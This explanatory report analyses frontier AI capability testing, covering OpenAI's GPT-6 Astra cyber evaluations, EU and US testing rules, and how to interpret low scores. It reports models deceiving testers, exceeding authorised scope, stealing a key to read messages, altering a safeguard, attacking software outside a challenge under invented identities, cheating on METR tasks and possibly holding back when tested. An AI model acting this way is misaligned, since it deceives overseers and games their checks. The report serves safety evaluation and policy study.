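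Experts then tested the model on a browser and an operating system, both well protected. OpenAI reports that Astra built a complete attack on the browser that let it run commands on the computer when someone opened a web page stored in a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This evidence bears much more directly on the threshold than any benchmark percentage, because the model did on real software what the threshold describes. But a few successful attacks can't establish that the model would succeed against "many" systems or with flaws of every severity, so OpenAI had to extrapolate. Because the threshold triggers stronger protection, OpenAI was right to err on the side of caution.

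### One model with different access for different users

Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public entirely, while OpenAI divided access by capability. OpenAI offers the general version for tasks such as finding and fixing security problems in code, but that version will not write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

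A division like this depends on the safeguards, because the model has the dangerous skill no matter who is using it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software has to catch the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI also makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk.

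One dangerous strength therefore affected the product for all users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Whether a broad score played a part

The benchmarks and expert tests that OpenAI cites in *Path to Astra* as evidence for the Critical level all concern cyber skills, and none of the evidence is a broad score. The closest to a broader signal is the advance in coding that the company mentioned in August, and coding is closely related to hacking. OpenAI assessed its other two domains separately, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High for biological and chemical weapons and below High for AI self-improvement.

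If OpenAI had used the Artificial Analysis index, a general measure of capability, to choose which models to test in depth, Astra would have looked like a routine update. It scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, although its cyber skills had improved enough to reach a new threshold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the index, well above Astra, but only 30.4% on ExploitGym. The two companies' test conditions may differ, however.

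Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, by contrast, was eight times Sol's on the same harness, so the two broad measures gave conflicting evidence about whether Astra was a large step. A developer could reasonably have taken the ARC-AGI-3 result as a reason for more testing, but a puzzle score would not have given it a reason to test browser exploits in particular.

### More capable, but less willing to stay in scope

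OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the work it was allowed to do, without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. OpenAI treats the case as separate from its training pause in September, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

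Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra at complex tasks. A capability profile would probably have shown progress and no new gap. The reported problems concerned propensity. GPT-6.1 Astra could presumably describe its actions correctly and ask for permission, but sometimes it did neither. The press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell below OpenAI's standard.

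A model's propensity to refuse can also make it look less capable than it is. One of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the threshold for concern is 80%. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, a score of 63%, but it refused or evaded another 16. When OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra was right on about 86% of the questions it answered. The low score reflected its safety training, which a successful jailbreak might get around.

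### When persistence helps and when it does harm

GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Jain told the *Journal* that keeping a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles is difficult. Three hypothetical versions of a model, with the same skills but different levels of persistence, show why.

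| Version | Completes a long, difficult task | Goes beyond its authorised scope |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up early | 40% | 0.1% |
| Moderately persistent | 60% | 0.5% |
| Very persistent | 75% | 4% |

If the developer accepts overstepping in at most 1% of tasks, it should release the middle version. The last version would score highest on a test of ability, but its persistence would be mistaken for skill. The usual formulas of item response theory don't suit persistence, because in them a higher level of a trait always raises the chance of success. The best level of persistence is somewhere in the middle and depends on the task.

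Researchers have started to measure such tendencies separately. Costa, reviewing sixteen kinds of measurement, says capability alone gives an incomplete picture. Propensity profiles also show whether a system tends towards or away from behaviour that matters for performance and safety. The review cites *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, the 2026 study that borrows ADeLe's rubrics, for this idea. It also describes using item response theory to measure several safety tendencies separately instead of merging them into one score.

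OpenAI does not use the term for its own tests, but the system card has enough information for a rough propensity profile. The first four rows below describe tests run at maximum reasoning effort or in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of the rates estimates how often such behaviour occurs in normal use.

| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a safety monitor that has blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
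| Looks for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board for AI agents | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended harmful outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

This profile is uneven too, and averaging the rows would hide that. A model that never attacked the planted target still looked for a way around almost one in five warnings. The rates are also rather unstable. OpenAI's publications give 48%, 55.4% and 56% for Sol's attacks on planted targets, so a difference of a few points between two models would mean little.

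These tests mattered for the release because OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the skill to cause serious harm. It had to show that criminals could not access that skill and that the model would not use it unprompted. Most of the seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concern the model's behaviour or the safeguards around it. Similar evidence about scope and honesty thus supported releasing GPT-6 Astra and stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

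### Why good behaviour in a test proves less than success

A model that lacks an ability can pass a fair test of it only by luck or cheating, so success is strong evidence of the ability. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of a general tendency to behave well, because the model may behave well only in the situations testers thought of, or only when it detects signs of testing.

The UK AI Security Institute found such a situation when it gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. The system card reports that Astra sometimes attacked open-source software outside the challenge, inventing identities to deceive the developers and first offering them useful code to win their trust. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they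 more explicitly ruled it out. Astra's rate was zero in OpenAI's planted-target test, which had also used very hard hacking tasks.

The rate of harmful outcomes depends on the instructions as well as the model, just as the ARC-AGI-3 score depended on the harness. In the office tasks, a policy on when to ask for approval reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. An assessor who tested only with the policy would underestimate how much the two models differ without it.

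Astra's awareness of tests makes the results harder to interpret. In the institute's simulations, it often considered that its surroundings might not be real. The attacks are much weaker evidence of danger if Astra attacked only targets that it correctly believed were simulated, and the institute was running further experiments to find out whether it did. Apollo Research, another outside group, had three days with the model. At maximum effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 50.6% of samples. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

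OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own employees and letting each model write the next step. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's flagged attempts, the user asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages. In another, it changed a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

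This is probably the best evidence that Astra's behaviour improved, because the tasks were real and OpenAI had not chosen them to provoke failure. Thirty-four flags is a rate of about one in 1,600 tasks, but a million similar tasks would produce roughly 630 flags. The rate outside the company could be quite different, because the public uses the model for other work. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model behaves reliably elsewhere.

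On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. An agent that works continuously has more chances to overstep than one that answers a single request, so the earlier rates may not apply to dots.

At the end of September, OpenAI was planning to look for the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems and to use further training that rewards the right behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company still intended to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. If the retraining works, a later model could have nearly the same capability profile as the withheld one and still be fit for release.

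## What European and American rules ask of capability tests

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily. The European Union legally requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, while the United States government offers tests that developers can decline. Under the European rules, broad measures of capability determine which models are covered, and narrower tests determine what their developers must do. As far as the public knows, the American framework tests only hacking skill.

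### Which models the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act defines such a model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers have extra duties if their model poses systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models.

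Under Article 51 of the European Union's Act, a model enters this stricter group if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

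The Commission bases its own decisions on the criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used for training, and the kinds of input and output. The annex, as adopted in 2024, also lists benchmarks and evaluations of general capabilities: how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. Other criteria concern the model's reach, such as its number of business users. The annex sets no required level for any of these capabilities and assigns them no weights. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, calls for an overall assessment and for benchmarks that are "strong predictors of generality".

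The phrase "match or exceed" is unclear when models have uneven capability profiles. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a general index but lower on a test of writing exploits, so which is more advanced depends on the measure. Both can probably be classified by training compute, but a smaller specialised model could be dangerous in one field while being less capable overall than the most advanced models.

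The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for advanced models worry instead that the compute threshold may soon cover too many models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the code for about 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold, let developers contest the presumption quickly, or explore criteria based on capability.

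### Four abilities as a definition of generality

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has published six studies by outside experts on such questions. One of them, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposes using cognitive abilities to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but doesn't address whether it poses systemic risk.

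They start with 14 abilities, drawn partly from the same theory of human intelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues used, and keep four to reduce the work for developers:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They leave out abilities such as memory, planning, vision and social interaction, and accept that another selection could be defensible. They recommend measuring the four abilities they selected with ADeLe, which some of them helped to develop, and then averaging the results or counting how many abilities reach a required level.

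The researchers tried this on the 15 models from the ADeLe study. The number that qualify depends heavily on the required average:

| Required average | Models that qualify | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | o1, o1-mini, GPT-4o, three DeepSeek models, the two largest Llama models |
| 4.0 | 4 | o1, o1-mini, the two largest DeepSeek models |
| 4.5 | 1 | o1 |

The ordinary average, the geometric mean and the harmonic mean give the same result at these three levels, so Burden and colleagues consider the ordinary average a reasonable choice. But the formulas agree because these models are about equally good at the four selected abilities. If the list had included long-term memory, a model like GPT-5, which scored zero for memory storage in the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, could pass with the ordinary average and fail with the harmonic mean.

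The researchers suggest that a level of 4.0 fits the intuition that models like GPT-4o are general-purpose, but their table puts GPT-4o at 3.90, and Llama-3.1-405B averages 3.73. Under another recital, models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should count as general, and Llama has 405 billion parameters. A level of 4.0 would therefore exclude models that the Act was apparently meant to cover.

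Counting passes has a different weakness. If the rules covered only models that reached the level in all four abilities, a developer could avoid them by keeping one ability slightly too low. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three of the four, so a developer would have to keep two abilities too low.

They also want to express the levels in terms of human performance. Directly testing a question that only one person in 100,000 can answer would take about 100,000 people, so they propose extrapolating from easier questions. The scale would then be least certain at the top, where the most advanced models are.

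The study has no legal force and does not represent the Commission's position. It leaves the choice of threshold to the authorities. The same is true of the other studies in the collection. One of them, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining many benchmarks into a measure with few dimensions to identify high-impact capabilities. Another, *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, considers comparing capability profiles before and after a modification to help decide whether the result is legally a new model. Profiles may be better suited to that task, because it requires evidence that the model's behaviour has changed, not a prediction of harm.

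### What a developer has to test before release

Once a model falls into the systemic-risk group, generality matters much less. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet the extra duties. Companies sign it voluntarily, and following it does not conclusively prove that they comply with the Act.

Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They always have to examine four risks:

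- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each of these, the company defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A policy like Anthropic's, which has no cyber threshold, would not be enough on its own. The company may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation.

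The company considers general abilities earlier, when it works out what could go wrong. The Code lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of risk. Some are dangerous skills, such as cyberattack, but others, such as learning new tasks, long-term planning and reasoning about oneself, could belong in a cognitive battery. The Code separately lists ten propensities, including a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. It also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which allows broad tests but doesn't require them.

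The elicitation rules require testers to at least match what relevant attackers could get out of the model, and to give it tools and software similar to those it will have in use. A developer that tested a model like Astra only with ARC Prize's Standard harness would probably not meet this standard. Burden and colleagues instead want every model tested with identical tools and settings, much as ARC Prize does with that harness.

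Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it counts as similarly safe to an earlier one or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, while Apollo Research had three days to test Astra.

The company then reports its results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include a justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim report. The Code does not require the company to wait for the office's approval.

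### When a new model counts as similarly safe

A signatory can skip some of this work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

The comparison has three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. It must not know of any difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities must also be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.

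The word "all" rules out a comparison of averages, as two invented models show:

| Benchmark | Reference model | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| General knowledge | 80 | 75 | 68 |
| Coding | 75 | 72 | 62 |
| Cyberattack | 40 | 37 | 55 |
| Biology relevant to weapons | 50 | 48 | 45 |
| **Average** | **63** | **59.6** | **58** |

Model C meets the condition. Model D has the lowest average but fails the condition for cyberattacks because its score there is 15 points above the reference. The Code applies the comparison to one risk at a time, so D could still count as similarly safe for biological weapons, where its general and biology scores are all below the reference. This rule is stricter than a general ranking, such as Anthropic's placement of Opus 4.8 below Mythos Preview.

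Under the Code's one exception, a company may disregard a minor increase in capability if it causes no material increase in risk. If D had scored 41 for cyberattack, the company could argue that the extra point does not materially increase the risk. The condition about risk matters because a small gain in capability can have a large effect if it removes a bottleneck.

Random error makes the rule harder to apply. A new model with exactly the same abilities as the reference would score higher on about half of the benchmarks by chance. With five independent benchmarks, it would score at or below the reference on all of them only about 3% of the time. The Code's tolerance for negligible error makes the rule easier for such a model to meet, but the wide safety margin the Code requires for measurement error makes it harder. The Code doesn't give a number for either.

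Benchmarks that are too easy create the opposite problem, because if both models score 100%, the new one passes the comparison however much better it is at harder tasks. A model that refuses to answer can also score below its actual ability, as Astra did in OpenAI's biology test. The Code reduces these problems by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and applying its elicitation rules to them.

A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also stop updating its report every six months. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the skipped work.

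### The American test of hacking skill

The American rules come from a short presidential order, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and cybersecurity, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

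The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, so the government can't use a test result under this framework to stop a launch.

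*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the agencies had met the deadline, according to a White House official, and were discussing the next steps. The tests measure how well models can attack computer systems.

The order defines a covered model without reference to generality. A cyber test could identify a model like Astra, whose hacking skills improved far more than its score on one general index. But the order has no similar process for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so a model could be very dangerous in those areas without being covered.

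| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under the stricter rules | Training compute, general capabilities or reach | A classified test of cyber skills |
| Risks the developer or government examines | Four specified risks and any others the developer identifies | Cyberattack |
| Who sets the capability levels | The developer, which must justify them to the AI Office | The agencies, with the final decision on covered models left to the NSA director |
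| What follows | Legal duties to assess and reduce the risks | Voluntary early access for the government |

### Secret thresholds and a weak testing centre

Neither the American benchmark nor the threshold is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. It recommends using federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, as independent assessors, and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

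The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to produce key documents about the framework for the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train on them and detailed attack tasks might help criminals. Those reasons apply less to the general method, including how much computing power a model gets, whether testers remove its refusals, and what counts as success. Without knowing the method, outsiders can't tell whether a model that falls below the threshold is weak or was poorly tested.

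A civilian testing centre could publish some of that information, but the existing American one has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) describes a centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

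Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that findings could be altered or suppressed as a result. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both are possible, but the centre's influence is of limited use to outsiders if it publishes nothing.

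Secrecy about testing is not entirely new. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the centre's parent institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not cover every leading company. In September 2026, Trump asked leading companies to regulate themselves under another voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

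### Whether cognitive profiles belong in law

The best argument for putting profiles into law is that training compute and size are poor measures of what a model can do. In the study by Burden and colleagues, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters averaged 4.13, while a Llama model almost 30 times its size averaged 3.73. A law based on measured abilities could cover a small but capable model and leave out a large one that is no longer near the frontier. It could also outlast individual benchmarks, because evaluators can replace the questions and keep the scale.

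But under a legal threshold, small differences in scores can have large consequences. If a model's true average is 4.1 and the measurement has a standard error of 0.2, its measured score will fall below a threshold of 4.0 about 31% of the time. Developers who want to avoid the rules would also have a reason to aim for low scores, and a deliberate drop of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

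The more basic objection is that nobody has shown which cognitive profile makes a model dangerous. A threshold for reasoning or planning would require evidence that it separates models that can cause a particular harm from those that can't. Tests of the harmful task provide more direct evidence, which is why both the European Code and the American order rely on them.

These objections are much weaker when a profile can only add models to the group that needs testing. A false alarm makes some extra work for the developer, while a model the profile misses can still be added for its compute, its reach or a dangerous skill. A profile that could remove a model from the group would need much better evidence. If the Commission makes it easier for developers to contest the compute presumption, as the Code's drafters want, it should therefore ask those developers for tests of the dangerous skills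 as well as a low general profile.

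## How to read a gap before release

A developer that wants to rely on a low score has to show that the model lacks the ability and that this lack prevents harm. The model may have an ability that the test did not bring out, and an attacker may be able to work around a real weakness.

### Five causes of a low score

The score alone doesn't reveal its cause. An assessor has to change something about the test and see whether the result moves.

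| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is absent | Everything below, up to the means of a realistic attacker | The score stays low |
| The test covers the ability poorly | Add more varied questions; have experts review the questions and the failed attempts | The model succeeds on better questions, or its failures come from something else |
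| Elicitation was weak | Provide better tools and prompts, more computation, or further training on similar tasks (fine-tuning) | The score rises |
| The model held back | Fine-tune it, read its reasoning, examine its internal state, make the test more realistic | The score rises after a little training, or the reasoning explains the failure |
| The ability is present but unreliable | Repeat the same questions many times | The model occasionally succeeds |

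An assessor can establish absence only by elimination, so the conclusion depends on how much the assessor has tried.

Poor coverage is often easiest to see in the record of a failed attempt. When Claude Mythos Preview first failed to complete a simulated industrial attack, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model got stuck in the IT sections of the network. The failure was therefore weak evidence about its skill against industrial equipment, although the final score looked like a gap there.

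A gap may reflect unreliability, and the number of attempts mostly determines how far a test can rule this out. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With no success in 50 attempts the limit is about 6%, and with none in 300 it is about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same kind of calculation for harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none in a test of 520 prompts.

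These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of similar questions, and a model that fails one is more likely to fail the rest. By Kaur's formula, 520 questions in groups of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

### How far more computation moves a score

The best recent evidence on weak elicitation concerns the token budget, which limits how much text a model can process and produce in one attempt. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports how this limit affects results on cyber tests. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length at the same success rate rose to about 14 hours. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so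 the higher figure is a slight extrapolation, but the increase is still large.

For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only with 10 million tokens or more. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours.

The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In a capability profile, this could look like a gap in planning even if the model had only run out of tokens.

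In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested whether the effect extends beyond cybersecurity by giving six models larger budgets than usual on five other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
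| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, since the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

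An assessor can use the curve of score against token budget to decide whether a low score is final. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower bound on the model's capability. If it has levelled off, more tokens probably won't help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score on "The Last Ones", which McFadyen and colleagues interpret as an apparent limit of its capability. Levelling off is much better evidence of a gap than a single failure, although a poor harness can also make a curve level off too early.

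Feedback can matter as much as computation. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit several answers raised the success rate by 9.3 points if they received no feedback, and by 25.2 points if they learned whether each answer was right. An attacker breaking into a computer usually sees at once whether an exploit works, while someone trying to make a pathogen may wait weeks to find out, or may never know. A realistic test should give the model the feedback its user would have.

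McFadyen and colleagues also separate reach from reliability. A model reaches a task if it solves it in at least two of five attempts, and its reliability is its success rate across attempts at the tasks it reaches. Requiring two successes filters out lucky successes, which makes sense for comparing models. But an assessor of a dangerous skill should also look at tasks that a model solved only once, because an attacker may need only one success.

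How hard a developer should try to elicit a model's capabilities depends on who might misuse the model. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's framework a score of 75% on this point because it ties elicitation to the resources of likely attackers and lists fine-tuning and teams of agents among its methods. They wanted more detail, such as how much computation the company would use for fine-tuning. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing risk. The exception is automated AI research, where Google doesn't expect others to try much harder than it does.

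### When a model holds back

A model may score low because its safety training makes it refuse, because it recognises the test and behaves differently, or because it is trying to look weak. More questions and a larger budget can't rule out these explanations, because the model may still hold back on every question.

Deeper access to the model helps evaluators interpret a gap. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who can read a model's reasoning can better distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit. Evaluators who can see the probability of each possible next token can estimate performance more precisely than from a few sampled answers. Fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do, and access to its internal workings can reveal abilities that don't show in its answers.

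A higher score after fine-tuning could mean that the ability was hidden or that the training taught it. To help tell which, an assessor could train a clearly weaker model on the same examples. If only the stronger model improves sharply, it probably had most of the ability already. Whether the ability was hidden or taught matters less if users will be able to fine-tune the released model, since they could produce the ability either way.

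Outside evaluators often have little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, those with three weeks or less usually can't build a special harness or repeat failed tests, so their negative results are often preliminary.

### What a negative result is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Before testing, an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability. If the model lacks the capability, there is a 2% chance that the test will wrongly show it. The test's miss rate $m$ is the chance that it fails to detect a capability the model really has. After a negative result, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has the capability:

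$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{0.3\,m}{0.3\,m + 0.7 \times 0.98}$$

The result is easier to follow with 1,000 such models, of which 300 have the capability.

| | Test misses 20% | Test misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the capability that test negative | 60 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| Models without it that test negative | 686 of 700 | 686 of 700 |
| All models that test negative | 746 | 866 |
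| Chance that one of these has the capability | 8% | 21% |

A negative result lowers the probability from 30% to about 8% with the better test, but only to about 21% with the worse one. A positive result would be strong evidence on either test, raising the probability to 94% with the better one and 90% with the worse one.

The acceptable probability depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should approve the release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 in 100 or lower. In the example above, the test could then miss no more than about 2% of real cases.

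A second test helps only if it can detect a capability that the first one missed. After two negative results from independent tests that each miss 60% of capable models, the probability that the model has the capability falls to about 14%. If both tests use the same weak harness and always miss the same models, it stays at about 21%. Kaur similarly warns that an expert who tries 100 attacks, each building on the last, has completed one trial rather than 100. An independent trial requires someone else to start from scratch.

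Kaur proposes measuring the miss rate with a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If the test detects the capability in eight of ten runs on the control, its miss rate is probably around 20%. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. The control also has to resemble the model under assessment. If the model under assessment recognises tests and the control does not, the real miss rate is higher than the measured one.

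A broad capability profile can help an assessor estimate how likely a model is to have a dangerous capability before testing for it. That estimate affects how much reassurance a negative result should give. Suppose the test misses the capability in 20% of the models that have it. If the assessor starts at 10% based on the profile, a negative result lowers the estimate to about 2%. If the model is strong in most of the abilities that the dangerous task requires, the assessor might start at 60%, and the same result would lower the estimate to only 23%.

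### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes the score depends on how the evaluator counts attempts in which the model cheated. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

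| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | No reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

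When a model cheats on a task, that attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting all such attempts as failures assumes it never could, and counting them as successes assumes it always could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting estimates robust. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. METR also thinks the prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help.

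The cheating is useful evidence for someone assessing cyber skills. In some tasks, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's usual method counts this as a failure at programming, but the exploits also show some skill at breaking into systems.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. A specific test had failed, so METR relied on broader evidence, namely other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than a good measurement because OpenAI supplied the scores and a trend can't rule out a sudden jump. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, though METR writes that it did not change its conclusions in response.

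METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned that the model had learned to avoid detection.

### Whether a real gap protects anyone

If further tests confirm that a model is bad at planning, that weakness protects people only if the harmful task requires planning that nobody else can supply. Formulas such as the soft minimum can describe how abilities combine, but the assessor still needs evidence from the task itself. A simple experiment is to give the model a good plan and see whether it can complete the rest of the task.

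In a hypothetical attack that requires both planning and execution, the model produces a good plan 10% of the time and carries out a good plan 80% of the time. Working alone, it completes the attack in 8% of attempts. If a human who produces a good plan 90% of the time does the planning instead, the rate rises to 72%, even though the model's ability profile is the same.

| Who would cause the harm | Can they supply the missing planning? | Protection from the gap |
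|---|---|---|
| An expert team | Usually, from its own members | Little |
| A novice | Perhaps, with a second model or a ready-made tool | Some |
| The model acting on its own | Only if it can get tools or help from other models | Most |

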